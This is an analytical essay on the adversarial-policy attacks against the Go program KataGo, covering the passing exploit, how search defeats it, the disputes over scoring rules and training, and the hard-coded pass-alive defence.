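Tony Wang, one of the paper's two lead authors and a novice at Go, played against the adversary to see whether it could beat a weak human. By then the team had two adversaries, and the paper's main diagram of an amateur beating "our adversarial policy" does not say which one is meant. *Human games*, another page of the project's website, lists the games separately. The pass-adversary, which is the one that wins by getting KataGo to pass, lost to Wang both times:

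| Adversary | Wang's margin as White | Wang's margin as Black |
|---|---|---|
| Pass-adversary | 314.5 | 253.5 |
| Cyclic adversary | 65.5 | 36.5 |

The first of these margins is close to the largest possible. Excluding komi, Wang led by 308 points, so the adversary had at most 26 of the board's 361 points. In the second game it had at most 50. The games lasted 428 and 473 moves, more than the number of points on the board, so Wang had evidently captured many stones instead of passing and leaving them on the board.

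The adversary was at a disadvantage in these games because its search modelled Wang as Latest playing with a single visit, which is a poor model of a human beginner. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model would have made much difference, because their adversaries did not do well even against KataGo checkpoints other than those they were trained to beat. That argument is indirect, and two games by one player are a small sample, but margins of more than 250 points leave little doubt that Wang played better Go.

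Wang's wins complete the cycle of winners the researchers had been looking for, and so show that the adversary had not found a faster way to become a strong Go player. Game theorists call a game without such cycles transitive.

The adversary is a very bad player, yet it beat Latest almost every time. Wang and colleagues contrast this with an argument by Czarnecki and colleagues that real games such as Go become more transitive as the players improve, so cycles should be common among beginners and rare among experts. If that held for KataGo, self-play would be a fairly safe way to train it, since a version that beat all the earlier ones would have few weaknesses left for a bad player to exploit.

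Reddit commenter Background-Try3987 objected that a human who did not know the scoring rules would also lose to the adversary. Wang knew both the rules and how the adversary won its games. An equally weak player used to removing dead stones by agreement might well have surrounded most of the board, passed, and lost on the Tromp-Taylor count. Wang's wins show that the adversary is easy to beat once a player knows to capture the dead stones before passing, but they don't show whether KataGo, which receives the scoring rules as part of its input, should have done the same.

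## Why a little search stops the exploit

The pass-adversary wins because KataGo passes without checking what happens if its opponent passes too. That check needs only two moves of look-ahead and ends in a finished game, which KataGo can score exactly from the rules. Wang and colleagues later found that the adversary could not beat Latest once Latest used 32 or more visits per move.

### From an estimate to an exact result

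In the games KataGo loses without search, the policy head favours a pass, the value head predicts an almost certain win, and the program has no way to check either output.

When search reaches the end of a game, it records the actual result instead of the value head's estimate. The line "KataGo passes, the adversary passes" therefore counts as a certain loss, whatever the value head predicted one move earlier. Most visits, however, end in a new position that the value head has to evaluate, and if it is wrong about a whole class of positions, the search only collects more wrong estimates.

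A search can check this mistake more easily than most mistakes in Go, because two consecutive passes end the game and the search can always reach that end in two moves. As Adam Gleave pointed out in xutw21's Reddit thread, a search usually cannot reach the end of the game and has to rely on the value head to judge the last position in each line.

Search helps much less against the cyclic attack, because KataGo's value head typically keeps predicting a win until shortly before the adversary captures the large ring of stones, often until one move before. Wang and colleagues report that their cyclic adversary won 77.6 percent of 500 games against Latest with 2,048 visits, and that a version with more training won 72 percent of 25 games against Latest with 10 million visits.

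### A worked example

Suppose KataGo is to move in a position where passing loses but capturing a dead stone wins. The policy head gives the pass an 80 percent probability, the capture 15 percent, and all other moves combined 5 percent. The value head gives KataGo a 99 percent chance of winning in every unfinished position.

The first visit evaluates the current position, so one visit is the same as no search. The second follows the policy head's highest-probability move, the pass, and the value head rates the resulting position at 99 percent. The third visit follows the pass again and tries a reply for the opponent. If that reply is also a pass, the game ends in a loss for KataGo, and the average for passing drops from 99 to 49.5 percent.

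Capturing is now clearly the better move, but the search does not switch to it at once, because the high probability the policy head gives the pass still earns it a large exploration bonus. The table uses the formula given earlier for the adversary's turns, which ordinary search also uses on the searching player's own turns. Values are chances of winning, from 0 to 1, and α is 1. An untried move starts with the average value of everything searched so far, minus a penalty of 0.18.

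| Visit | Average for the pass beforehand | Score of the pass | Score of the capture | Move explored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.99 | 1.39 | 0.96 | Pass |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.69 | Pass |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.58 | Pass |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.52 | Pass |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.49 | Pass |
| 8 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.47 | Capture |

After eight visits, the search has explored the pass six times and the capture once. KataGo chooses its move by these counts, so it would probably still pass, even though the pass averages 17 percent and the capture 99 percent. From the ninth visit on, the capture has a much higher score and gets every visit. It leads nine to six after 16 visits and 25 to six after 32. With a temperature of 0.5, the chance of passing would be 97 percent at 8 visits, 31 percent at 16 and 5 percent at 32.

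The exact numbers depend on the constants I have assumed, and KataGo's real search has further refinements. But a commenter in xutw21's thread described the same delay as a known problem with this kind of search. The policy head's preference always has some influence on which move the search tries, and with very few visits, the search gives too many of them to a move that keeps returning a loss. The commenter believed that a newer selection rule developed for DeepMind's program MuZero would fix this, and Gleave said the team would look into it.

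### Why a handful of visits may miss the reply

The example also assumed that the search tries the opponent's pass first. An ordinary search uses KataGo's own network to pick the opponent's replies, and that network may assign a pass a low probability. KataGo estimates that the opponent is more than a hundred points behind, and a player that far behind has no obvious reason to end the game. If the search tried three other replies first, it would evaluate each as a 99 percent win for KataGo and would not reach the losing reply until the sixth visit. A search of eight visits would then have only two left to find a better move.

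A commenter on a LessWrong post about Wang and colleagues' work explained the failure in much the same way. With very few visits, KataGo relies on its network's estimate of whether the opponent's pass is worth considering, and that estimate is wrong. With a reasonable number of visits, the search eventually tries the pass anyway and finds that KataGo loses.

KataGo also has to avoid passing on every turn when the adversary is ahead on the count, because a single early pass loses the game. Suppose a shallow search cuts the chance of a losing pass to 5 percent per turn. If the adversary stays ahead for 20 turns, the chance that KataGo passes at least once is still 64 percent.

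### Win rates against a searching KataGo

Wang and colleagues tested the pass-adversary against Latest with search, although the adversary had trained only against victims that did not search. Using 200 visits and A-MCTS-S, the search method that needs less compute, the adversary won every game against Latest without search but only 15.3 percent when Latest had 8 visits. A-MCTS-S plans for passes that a searching victim often does not make.

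With A-MCTS-R, which takes more compute and runs the victim's own search, the adversary won 87.8 percent of games against Latest when Latest used 8 visits. So Latest still passed too early in many positions, and the adversary could find them by simulating its search. The adversary's win rate fell to 8 percent when Latest used 16 visits and to zero at 32.

The games against KataGo with 8 visits look much like those against KataGo without search. *Pass attack*, on the project site *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the adversary taking a corner as before and winning if KataGo passes. The adversary loses when KataGo plays on to the end, which leaves a very full board.

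When Wang and colleagues gave the A-MCTS-S adversary more visits against Latest at 8 visits, its win rate did not rise. That is not very surprising, since a deeper search still relies on the same wrong predictions of Latest's moves. The simple hard-coded programs failed once Latest had about as many visits as it took to stop the adversary. Edge, the best of them, still won about half its games as White when Latest had up to 4 visits, but none of the programs did well when Latest had 32.

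Thirty-two visits were enough against this adversary, but these results do not prove that they make KataGo safe from every passing attack. An adversary trained against searching victims might have found positions where the search takes longer to try the second pass. Gleave raised a similar doubt in xutw21's thread, comparing search to gradient masking, in which a defence makes a weakness harder for an attacker to find without removing it. He thought KataGo might need closer to 1,600 visits than 100. Still, the search scores a finished game exactly, which is a good reason to expect it to deal with other early passes too.

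Timbers and colleagues' attack on DeepMind's replica of AlphaZero still won most of its games when the replica used 800 visits. By the same reasoning, a simple passing trick should have stopped working at far fewer visits if the replica's search scored two passes as the end of the game. This supports Gleave's view that the two teams had found different weaknesses.

### Earlier, much higher figures

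When the team first announced the exploit in November 2022, it reported far more success against a searching KataGo. The figures for the passing attack changed as follows:

| Version | Victim's search | Adversary's search | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First full version, November 2022 | 32 visits | A-MCTS-R | Over 99% |
| First full version | 64 visits | 4,096 visits | 54% |
| First full version | 128 visits | Various | Under 10% |
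| Abstract for a deep reinforcement learning workshop | "Near-superhuman" | Not given | Over 80% |
| Abstract for a machine learning safety workshop | "Near-superhuman" | Not given | Over 50% |
| January 2023 and final versions | 8 visits | A-MCTS-S, 200 visits | 15.3% |
| January 2023 and final versions | 8 visits | A-MCTS-R, 200 visits | 87.8% |
| January 2023 and final versions | 16 visits | A-MCTS-R, 200 visits | 8% |
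| January 2023 and final versions | 32 visits or more | A-MCTS-S or A-MCTS-R | 0% |

The two workshop abstracts by Wang and colleagues are nearly identical except for the win rate they give against a near-superhuman KataGo, which is more than 80 percent in one and more than 50 percent in the other. The lower figure matches the 54 percent at 64 visits in the first full version. The higher one may refer to a different number of visits.

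The January 2023 abstract reports a win rate of more than 77 percent against KataGo playing with search, but that figure is for the cyclic adversary. Readers can therefore easily miss the later fall in the early-passing exploit's win rate.

The largest change is at 32 visits, where A-MCTS-R went from winning nearly every game to winning none. No explanation appears to have been published. The January 2023 version gives the new figures without explaining why they differ from the old ones. Several of the team worked at FAR AI, a non-profit research organization, but the front page of its code repository, *Go Attack*, gives no win rates. A difference in the adversary's own search is unlikely to be the cause, since giving the adversary more visits did not affect the results in the later tests at 8 visits.

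### David Wu's attempt to reproduce the result

People doubted the early figures from the start. According to a LessWrong comment on the post about the work of Wang and colleagues, David Wu tried the published positions and could reproduce the error in the network without search, but he could not get KataGo to make the losing pass with even a tiny amount of search.

The commenter listed three possible reasons. KataGo's behaviour might have changed since the version the team used, or the team's modifications might have broken something. A bug in KataGo's own code for playing matches between two programs might also have let the attack succeed even against a searching victim. The commenter had the impression that Wu found this last reason quite plausible.

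If a bug kept the search from treating two passes as the end of the game, the search would also use the value head to evaluate the position after the second pass, and would get another confident prediction of a win. Looking ahead would then no longer expose the trick.

KataGo did have a fault like this. The release notes for version 1.12.3 list a fix for an issue where, depending on the settings, the search might not treat two consecutive passes as ending the game. According to FAR AI, the team's original adversaries date from before version 1.12, so their games could have run on code with the fault.

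I would not treat this as the explanation, though. The release notes do not mention the exploit, and the fault they describe was in two modes that people use to connect KataGo to other software or to analyse games. Wang and colleagues ran most of their games with a separate match command. If KataGo had completely failed to recognize the end of the game, it would also be unclear why the attack in the first version became so much weaker at 128 visits. A fault that appeared only in some positions might fit better, but nobody has published evidence of one.

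Wu's result also does not quite agree with the later figures, in which the adversary won 87.8 percent of games at 8 visits. Wu checked positions from games already played, whereas an adversary using A-MCTS-R can look for new positions where that particular search still fails. A few visits may well prevent KataGo's mistake in most of the published positions but not in others that the adversary can find.

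### How strong the beaten versions were

Wang and colleagues estimated Latest's strength at about 2,588 without search and about 2,913 with 8 visits, on the Elo scale used by goratings.org, which ranks professional players. The 8-visit version should therefore win about 87 percent of its games against the version without search.

The leading European professional had a rating of 2,979 and the best player in the world 3,845. Latest with 8 visits was therefore close to the top of European Go, but would be expected to win only about one game in 200 against the world's best player. By these estimates, superhuman play starts at around 128 visits, and Wang and colleagues call Latest superhuman without reservation at 512. On the later figures, the passing exploit works against KataGo at a professional level, but stops working at well below the number of visits KataGo needs to be superhuman.

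Wu objected to the early version's description of KataGo with 64 visits as "near-superhuman". In xutw21's thread, he argued that this might be true in positions like those in KataGo's training, but the adversary's positions were nothing like them. If 64 visits are barely enough for superhuman play in familiar positions, he expected KataGo to need more in unfamiliar ones. He added that even with tens of thousands of visits, KataGo can miss an important tactic that the human players in a professional game judged correctly.

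People also rarely use KataGo with so little search. Wu said that its training games at the time typically used 1,500 visits for each move that the network learned from, and that serious competitions use millions or tens of millions. Another commenter in the thread got 200 visits per second on a GTX 1650, a cheap graphics card. At that speed, the 32 visits that defeated the adversary take about a sixth of a second.

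### Whether the network alone counts as KataGo

Critics dismissed the result because of these figures. One of them wrote in xutw21's thread that the team had broken one component in isolation and then drawn conclusions about very different systems. KataGo's policy head suggests moves for the search to examine, and its designers never needed it to be safe or to read out every capture by itself. The LessWrong commenter who explained the missed reply made the same point, adding that if the network alone could solve every problem, KataGo would not need to search.

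Gleave answered that many systems use only a network. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, and AlphaStar, which played StarCraft II, both reached a high level without search, and adding search to such systems was itself a research problem. In many real situations, a program cannot search ahead because it cannot predict how the world will respond to its actions. Gleave argued that if a strong network can have a weakness like this one, developers of those systems should worry about it too.

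The critic replied that OpenAI Five and AlphaStar rely almost entirely on their networks, with fewer safeguards around them, so those networks should be more robust. Gleave saw no reason to expect this, and recalled that some human players had found ways to exploit OpenAI Five. He accepted as fair the criticism that the team had tested a network designed to work with search as if it had been designed to work alone. He still thought the result was some evidence about networks in general, because KataGo's network plays very well alone in normal games and the team's earlier work had found similar weaknesses in simulated robots that never used search. But those robots were much less capable, so neither result comes from a strong network designed to play alone.

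Gleave also argued that KataGo's network should not be especially fragile without search, because training teaches the policy head to imitate the search. The network alone should then play roughly like an earlier version of KataGo with search. I think this is right for ordinary positions, but the imitation can only cover positions that come up in training. The commenter ummicantthinkof1 suggested how the network could have missed the passing trick. During training, KataGo's search may have tried placing hopeless stones in enemy territory, found the refutation, and rejected the idea. Neither side would then have played that way, so the policy head would never have had to learn the refutation.

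If that is what happened, the full program could already handle the trick, and the weakness appears only when search is removed. That supports the critics' view of KataGo itself. It is less reassuring for anyone who plans to use such a network without search, because good results in ordinary games would not have revealed the weakness.

Some people do use KataGo's network without search. Gleave pointed to bots on KGS, an online Go server, that play this way and regularly beat strong players. One of them, NeuralZ06, used the checkpoint just before Latest in the adversary's training series and was ranked 8 dan, near the top of the server's scale. Tony Wang, the novice who had beaten the adversary, copied its style against this bot and won by 18.5 points under the Tromp-Taylor rules. But the bot had friendlyPassOk on, which makes KataGo pass more readily. When Wang tried the same approach against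 KataGo with the settings from the experiments, he could not make it work.

Gleave asked the critic whether a win against KataGo at 600 visits would be convincing, or only one at 10,000 to 100,000. The passing exploit never came close to either standard, but the cyclic attack later met both. The objection about testing a component alone therefore applies only to the passing exploit.

Wu doubted that such errors had any general cure that did not resemble search. He wrote that people also misread optical illusions at first glance and correct themselves after a second or two of thought. Gleave was sympathetic but noted that most of the money and attention in AI was going into larger networks. Some researchers he had spoken to expected a network that reached human-level performance on average to become as robust as a human without further work, and he attacked KataGo partly to show that they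 were wrong.

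## Whether the scoring rules explain the loss

In November 2022, most objections to the exploit were about the rules, and they mixed three complaints. Some critics said that Wang and colleagues had tested KataGo under rules it had never trained on. Others assumed that KataGo's developers had set it to pass early as a courtesy to human opponents. Many Go players thought the Tromp-Taylor rules gave the win to the wrong side. Each complaint depends on different facts, so accepting one doesn't require accepting the others.

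### One position under four sets of rules

The complaint about training rests largely on one sentence, in which Wu writes that KataGo's self-play used Tromp-Taylor rules "modified to not require capturing stones within pass-alive-territory". In xutw21's Reddit thread, Kellin Pelrine at first called this "100% of the exploit". He argued that KataGo had learned to leave dead stones in its territory, because the training rules removed them, and then lost under rules that counted them. A LessWrong commenter quoted the same sentence, concluded that the attack would have failed if KataGo had trained on the unmodified rules, and guessed that the researchers had overlooked the difference.

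In fact, the researchers used the same modification, and it did not help KataGo because of the stones around its territory. A small board shows why. White stands for KataGo, Black for the adversary, and there is no komi:

```
4  .  .  B  W  .  W  .
3  .  .  B  W  .  W  B
2  .  .  B  W  .  W  .
1  .  .  B  W  .  W  .
   a  b  c  d  e  f  g
```

The black stone at g3 is dead. White can capture it by playing g2 and g4, and Black has no room to live in column g, where every point touches a white stone. Now suppose White passes and Black passes too.

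Under the plain Tromp-Taylor rules, Black has five stones and the eight empty points in columns a and b, for a total of thirteen. White has eight stones and the four empty points in column e, for a total of twelve. The three empty points in column g reach both colours and count for neither player, so Black wins by one.

Under the modified rules, the scoring program leaves the stone at g3 on the board because the white stones around it are not pass-alive. If White only passed, Black could fill column e in four moves and capture the white stones in column d, then fill column g and capture those in column f. With g3 still on the board, Black again wins by one.

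Under territory scoring with cleanup, the two passes end only the main part of the game. According to KataGo's rules page, the opponent of whoever passed last moves next, so White moves next here. White captures g3 in two moves in the second cleanup phase and gets a point back for each move. White wins nine to eight, with six empty points, one prisoner and two points for the moves, against Black's eight empty points.

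Two people using area scoring would just take g3 off the board. White would have eight stones and eight empty points, and win sixteen to twelve.

Before the passes, let Black add a stone at b2 and White one at e2. White's new stone joins the two white walls into a single chain with one hole at e1 and another at e3 and e4. Black can never fill both holes, so the whole chain is pass-alive and column g is pass-alive territory. The modified rules now remove the stone at g3:

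| Rules | Without b2 and e2 | With b2 and e2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Tromp-Taylor | Black wins 13–12 | Black wins 13–12 |
| Modified Tromp-Taylor | Black wins 13–12 | White wins 16–12 |
| Territory scoring with cleanup | White wins 9–8 | White wins 8–7 |
| Area scoring, players agree on dead stones | White wins 16–12 | White wins 16–12 |

The adversary's games resemble the board without e2. In the full-board example scored earlier, Black wins by 83.5 points under both versions of the Tromp-Taylor rules. White wins by 143.5 if the players agree on the dead stones, or if White captures them all during cleanup. The critics would have a good case if the games resembled the board with e2. A program trained under the modified rules could safely pass there, and a test under the plain rules would take away a win that the modified rules would have given it.

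Tony Wang wrote on LessWrong that none of the area-scoring rule sets KataGo had ever supported would have given the victim a win in the paper's sample games.

The LessWrong commenter withdrew the charge after looking up what pass-alive means. The conclusion was right, but the stated reason was slightly off. The commenter had checked whether the dead stones were pass-alive, and someone else pointed out that what matters is whether the stones surrounding them are.

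Pelrine also changed his mind after Gleave went through the definition with him. He had noticed that in some of the sample games, the adversary could capture something with two moves in a row, in local situations that could easily come up in a real game. He now thought there was "a lot of evidence" of something more than an exploit of the rules.

### How much of the training used these rules

KataGo could have trained under these rules and still have had too little practice with them. According to Wang and colleagues, it trained under modified Tromp-Taylor rules more than under any other single rule set. A footnote gives David Wu's estimate of that share as a few percent to perhaps 20 percent.

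The two statements are compatible because KataGo trained on so many combinations of rules. There are three rules on repetition, and players either may or may not capture their own stones. The options also include a "button", which awards half a point to the first player able to pass, and a "tax", which leaves certain empty points out of the count. The button works only with area scoring. Even without the tax, there are 18 combinations, and an even split would give each less than 6 percent, so a few percent could still be the largest share.

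Latest would have played many games under the modified Tromp-Taylor rules even if those games were a small share of its training. Three percent of its 56.6 million training games would be about 1.7 million, and 20 percent would be about 11 million. By comparison, the adversary needed about 92,000 games to learn how to win.

Wu's estimate also understates the relevant experience. The rules on repetition and self-capture do not affect whether a dead stone stops the territory around it from counting. Every form of area scoring in KataGo's training penalized the same early pass, so the share of games from which KataGo could have learned to avoid it must be larger than the share played under this one rule set.

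The games with territory scoring give the critics a better argument. With cleanup, an early pass loses no points, and capturing dead stones before the passes can even lose some. The same network therefore had to learn two opposite habits and choose between them based on a few numbers in its input.

Tony Wang cited the input tables in Wu's paper to show that KataGo's network receives the rules. Those tables list the repetition and self-capture rules and the komi, but not the scoring method, because all games in the first training run used area scoring. Later versions added a choice between area and territory scoring. Latest received this choice as an input, but that does not show that the network gave it enough weight in strange positions.

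If Latest had kept a habit from territory scoring, it would pass with dead stones on the board and predict a large win, much as Wang and colleagues observed. Its average forecast of 134.5 points is the kind of margin that territory scoring with cleanup would produce.

A researcher could test this by taking the positions in which Latest makes the losing pass, changing only the scoring rule in the network's input, and comparing the outputs. If the probability of passing and the predicted score hardly changed, the network would not be using the rule in these positions. If passing became much more likely under territory scoring, the network would be using the rule, though not enough to avoid the mistake. Nobody seems to have published this comparison.

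The network from Wu's first run would provide another test because it never trained with territory scoring. If it makes the same mistake, training with territory scoring cannot fully explain the mistake.

DeepMind's programs provide some indirect evidence. Wu, posting as lightvector, noted that AlphaGo had trained on a variation of the Tromp-Taylor rules, and a reader recalled a passing glitch in DeepMind's replica of AlphaZero. If the reader was right and the replica also trained on such a variation, then a program without any territory scoring had a similar weakness. Both assumptions are unconfirmed, so the evidence is weak.

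### The setting for friendly passing

KataGo has a setting, introduced in version 1.8.1, that makes its passing more like a human player's. The release notes call this "friendly passing". If the opponent has just passed and no move would gain anything, KataGo will more often pass in reply without first clearing away the dead stones.

KataGo turns friendly passing on when a user picks a named rule set such as Japanese, but leaves it off for the named Tromp-Taylor rules. Users who set the rules option by option control it with friendlyPassOk, which is off by default. The setting also changes the final score KataGo reports, which is the Tromp-Taylor count under the named Tromp-Taylor rules and an estimate with dead stones removed under other named rules.

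One of the first commenters in xutw21's thread suspected that KataGo lost because of features that make it pass to suit human opponents, who would be annoyed by a program that never passed. Gleave agreed that KataGo had such features and said the team had switched them off, along with some bonuses for passing when the score is close. This made KataGo harder to exploit, but the adversary still won. Wang and colleagues confirm that friendlyPassOk was off in every training and evaluation game, and they reject the idea that KataGo was passing to suit human opponents.

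The order of the passes is also evidence against this explanation. Friendly passing is a reply to an opponent's pass, but KataGo usually passes first in the games the adversary wins.

The friendlyPassOk setting does explain the game that Tony Wang won by hand against a KataGo bot on KGS. Friendly passing relies on someone removing the dead stones afterwards, and Wang could not repeat the win with the setting off. A poster on another Go server's forum wrote that some bots pass whenever their opponent does, leaving an odd position to score, and that the poster "didn't need to train a neural network for that". This is a fair comment on the KGS game but does not apply to the adversary's wins.

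A weaker version of the complaint is that training had encouraged early passing. Wu describes two measures that shorten the end of a game. One is a tiny bias towards passing when playing on would give the same score, and the other forbids moves in pass-alive territory after a certain number of consecutive passes.

Neither measure rewards the losing pass, because in the adversary's games passing and playing on lead to scores that differ by some 200 points, and KataGo's territory is not pass-alive. The measures may still have had an indirect effect by making passing common in finished positions, which the adversary's positions slightly resemble.

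### Whether the wrong player won

The Go players were right about how people would score these games. In xutw21's thread, Bitter_Ad_7063, who claimed to be 6 dan, had never heard of the Tromp-Taylor rules and called the research an insult to the Go community. Ancient_Lecture1594 wrote that people play only by Japanese or Chinese rules and that KataGo had won under both. On the Go server's forum, someone asked why anyone would have trouble counting the game, since all the borders were closed and White had plainly won.

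The researchers did not really dispute this. They explained on their website that they used Tromp-Taylor scoring because a program cannot automatically score a game under the rule sets that KGS supports.

Gleave went further in the Reddit thread and called Tromp-Taylor the standard for evaluation in computer Go. The commenter picardythird called this misleading, because players use Chinese or Japanese scoring far more often. Wu's own matches against the programs ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero used Tromp-Taylor, which shows that researchers had used these rules before. But a program resigned once its estimated chance of winning fell below 2 percent, so few lopsided games would have reached the final count. The matches therefore offer little evidence about how well KataGo handled dead stones at the end of a game.

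A LessWrong commenter compared the result to declaring that the first player with five stones in a row wins, and then boasting of beating KataGo. The comparison leaves out that KataGo, which never trained to play five in a row, did train on many games in which uncaptured stones outside pass-alive territory counted as alive.

KataGo did not have to choose between the two ways of scoring. In the full-board example, White gets the same 255.5 points under area scoring whether it captures every dead stone before passing or the players remove them by agreement. If a program does the counting, capturing the stones wins White the game.

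Capturing dead stones loses points under Japanese rules, but White's lead was large enough to allow for this. Even if each of the 25 stones took four moves to capture and Black passed throughout, White would lose 100 points of its 143.5-point lead and still win by 43.5. White would have won under all of these rule sets by playing on, but only under some by passing.

DontTakeAnyCrap, another commenter in the Reddit thread, compared the adversary to a beginner. Beginners sometimes place a stone in enemy territory, believing that the opponent must play four stones to remove it and that they will gain three points as a result. Against people, this fails because the opponent ignores the stone. Under Tromp-Taylor rules, the opponent must remove it, but doing so loses no points, so the beginner still gains nothing unless the opponent forgets to remove it.

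One LessWrong commenter found it strange that nobody had congratulated KataGo's developers. The commenter argued that KataGo exists to give people a Go program to play against and learn from, and that it had kept to the game people care about when a technical rule favored something else. The commenter later added that the situation was less clear-cut than it had first appeared, but another participant still liked the idea that KataGo had become more pleasant for people, even if that made it slightly easier to exploit.

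This may be a fair description of the effect, but as an explanation it is hard to reconcile with KataGo's predictions. Training adjusts the value head to predict who wins under the rules in force, so a program that passed out of consideration for its opponent could still have predicted that it was about to lose. Latest instead predicted a nearly certain win. With enough search, it also stops making the pass, even though the rules and the opponent are the same.

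Another suggestion on LessWrong was that KataGo gave too little weight to its margin of victory under area scoring. A commenter had watched it play a game and found that it captured only enough stones to win comfortably. According to this argument, if KataGo had given more weight to points, it would have captured them all and avoided the trap.

Wu's paper shows that KataGo's search already rewards larger wins. It adds a term for the score to the value of winning, which is 1, or losing, which is −1:

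```
score term = c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀) / b)
```

Here x is the final margin, x₀ is the margin the network predicts in the current position, b is the width of the board, and c was 0.4 for most of the first run. The curve flattens far from x₀, so large but unlikely gains add little to a move's value in the search.

When a predicted win by 134.5 points turns out to be a loss by 86 on a full-sized board, the score term is about −0.38, and the total falls from 1 to about −1.38. A search would have rejected the pass because of the lost game alone, and the lost points lower the total further. Increasing c would not have helped Latest avoid the pass, because its predicted score and winner were both wrong and, without search, it never calculated this total.

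### Why the network misjudges these positions

Tony Wang wrote on LessWrong that the adversary did win by a technicality, but one that "KataGo was trained to be aware of", and that the exploit triggered a failure that KataGo had trained to avoid. This is a stronger claim than that the test and training rules matched. He argued that search avoids the losing pass and that training makes the network imitate search, so the network had been trained to imitate play that avoids the mistake.

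A commenter replied that "programmed" would be more accurate than "trained". Programmers wrote the scoring rule into KataGo, so the search applies it correctly whenever it reaches two consecutive passes. The network learns only from the positions in its games. If those games rarely included large territories full of hopeless enemy stones at a moment when passing would lose, the network had little chance to learn about them. The commenter did not claim to know how rare such positions were.

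Wu's account of the training suggests that boards with many stray stones were very rare. Both players in self-play are the same strong program, and neither has much reason to throw away dozens of stones. Wu deliberately added some odd moves. In 2.5 percent of positions, KataGo also tried an alternative move, and in one in twenty of these cases it picked the move completely at random. It followed a quarter of these side branches for one more move, a quarter of those for another, and so on. This would teach the network how to answer a stray stone or two, but it would almost never produce a board with 25 of them.

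KataGo made such lessons even rarer by discarding data from nearly decided games. Wu's formula keeps a position with a probability of only 19 percent when a player's estimated chance of winning is 0.5 percent. Latest gave the adversary less than a 0.5 percent chance at the end of each of the 250 games that Wang and colleagues examined. If similar positions occurred in self-play, training would have dropped most of them because the network wrongly rated them as nearly decided.

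This fits ummicantthinkof1's explanation that search may have refuted the trick so reliably that the network never had to learn how to answer it. In xutw21's thread, the same commenter also suggested why passing in particular would expose this gap. Strong Go programs often play oddly when they are far ahead, filling their own territory or letting groups die. Normally this does little harm, because the lead shrinks until the position looks familiar again, and then the program plays well and wins. Two passes end the game while the position is still strange, before the program can recover.

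In that thread, Gleave attributed the weakness to self-play getting stuck in a narrow range of positions and no longer exploring. He estimated at the time that the team had trained the adversary for about 0.5 percent of KataGo's training time, and he did not expect another 0.5 percent of ordinary self-play to remove the weakness.

Pelrine suggested that KataGo might have learned to give up territory it did not need and then misjudged how much it could spare. He wanted to know whether it ever passed early enough in self-play to change the score. Gleave thought this quite possible, since a program that maximizes its chance of winning will give up points for a safer win. Wu's score term makes the idea less likely, because it penalized wasted points during KataGo's training, but counting the early passes in the self-play games would settle the question.

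Wu attributed the mistake to unfamiliar positions, and in xutw21's thread he gave an example unrelated to scoring. Mi Yuting's flying dagger is a very complicated opening pattern in which the best moves are often unusual. Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and probably other programs of the same type misjudged many of its variations because they had explored too few of them in self-play. People who had studied the pattern could beat them with it. KataGo avoids the problem only because its developers added hand-picked variations to its training, and Wu thought it would otherwise still be vulnerable to some of them.

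Michael Dennis's position, which inspired the project, is also one where KataGo fails without any dispute over dead stones. Black has several separate columns of stones and can win by connecting them and capturing a large white group. Wang and colleagues explain that Black needs only a simple plan, which is to connect two columns whenever White plays between them and otherwise to connect any other pair. When KataGo played both sides from this position, Black lost 48 percent of the games and won another 18 percent by only half a point. Black can lose the game by failing to answer a single threat, and KataGo did not keep to the plan for long enough.

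Unfamiliarity explains how a mistake could survive the training, but the network's high confidence in a win probably came from more familiar positions. When a strong player has walled off most of the board in a normal game, a few weak enemy stones inside rarely change who gets the area, because the player captures them if the rules require it. A network that learned from such games would predict a large win for White. That prediction would be right if White played on, but once White passes, it is right only if Black does not pass too.

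This explanation is consistent with the size of the forecast, and it could be true even if KataGo had learned the correct rules. Some confusion with territory scoring could also contribute, since it would push the forecast in the same direction. Only an experiment that changed the scoring rule in the network's input could distinguish the two explanations.

The LessWrong commenter who had preferred "programmed" to "trained" doubted that the gap was worth closing. The commenter imagined a road covered with realistic models of children, with a very few real children among them. A tired driver who had got used to the models might eventually hit a child, but this would not show that driving schools teach badly. The schools could train people for such a road, but they would then have less time to teach more common dangers. Similarly, the commenter argued, KataGo would have to use part of its network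 to spot this kind of nonsense, or else pass so cautiously that it annoyed people.

The adversary's much smaller network learned to judge these positions accurately, so recognizing the danger does not necessarily require a large network. However, the adversary's network did not also have to play Go well.

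## The rule that forbids early passing

Wang and colleagues stopped the passing exploit without retraining KataGo. They added a hard-coded rule, the pass-alive defence, which forbids KataGo from passing while it can still play outside its own safe territory. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, they wrote the rule for their own research, so that new adversaries would not just learn the passing exploit again. The rule defeats the pass-adversary completely and barely weakens KataGo in normal games. But it makes games much longer, and it can force KataGo to play a bad move when passing is the only good one.

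### How the rule works

The rule takes effect after KataGo's search and before KataGo chooses a move:

1. A function that was already in KataGo's code finds KataGo's pass-alive territory, the areas enclosed by groups that the opponent could never capture.
2. The rule sets the probability of every move inside that territory to zero.
3. If any other legal move remains, the rule also sets the probability of passing to zero.
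4. KataGo chooses among the remaining moves as usual, and passes if there are none.

On the small board used earlier to compare scoring rules, White lost by 13 to 12 after passing with a dead black stone at g3. The rule forbids that pass, because White has no pass-alive territory yet and plenty of legal moves. Suppose White plays e2 instead:

```
4  .  .  B  W  .  W  .
3  .  .  B  W  .  W  B
2  .  .  B  W  W  W  .
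1  .  .  B  W  .  W  .
   a  b  c  d  e  f  g
```

As before, this move makes column g pass-alive territory, so the stone at g3 no longer counts and White leads by 16 to 12.

White still may not pass, because the eight empty points in columns a and b are legal moves outside its territory. It has to keep placing stones in Black's area, even if they cannot survive. Captured stones do not count under area scoring, so White loses no points, but the game can go on for a long time. Under territory scoring, White would lose a point for each of these stones that Black could safely ignore.

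The ban on moves inside KataGo's own pass-alive territory is necessary because a pass-alive group is safe from the opponent but not from its owner. The pass-alive group from the first section is an example:

```
2  B  B  B  B  B
1  .  B  .  W  B
   a  b  c  d  e
```

If Black fills a1, White can surround the group from outside, play c1 and capture all eight stones.

KataGo would normally have no reason to play a1. But suppose a search of 100 visits spends 97 on the pass and one on each of three terrible moves like a1. Once the rule removes the pass, KataGo has to play one of the three. Wang and colleagues warn that without the second ban, KataGo could gradually fill in its own liberties and lose the whole territory.

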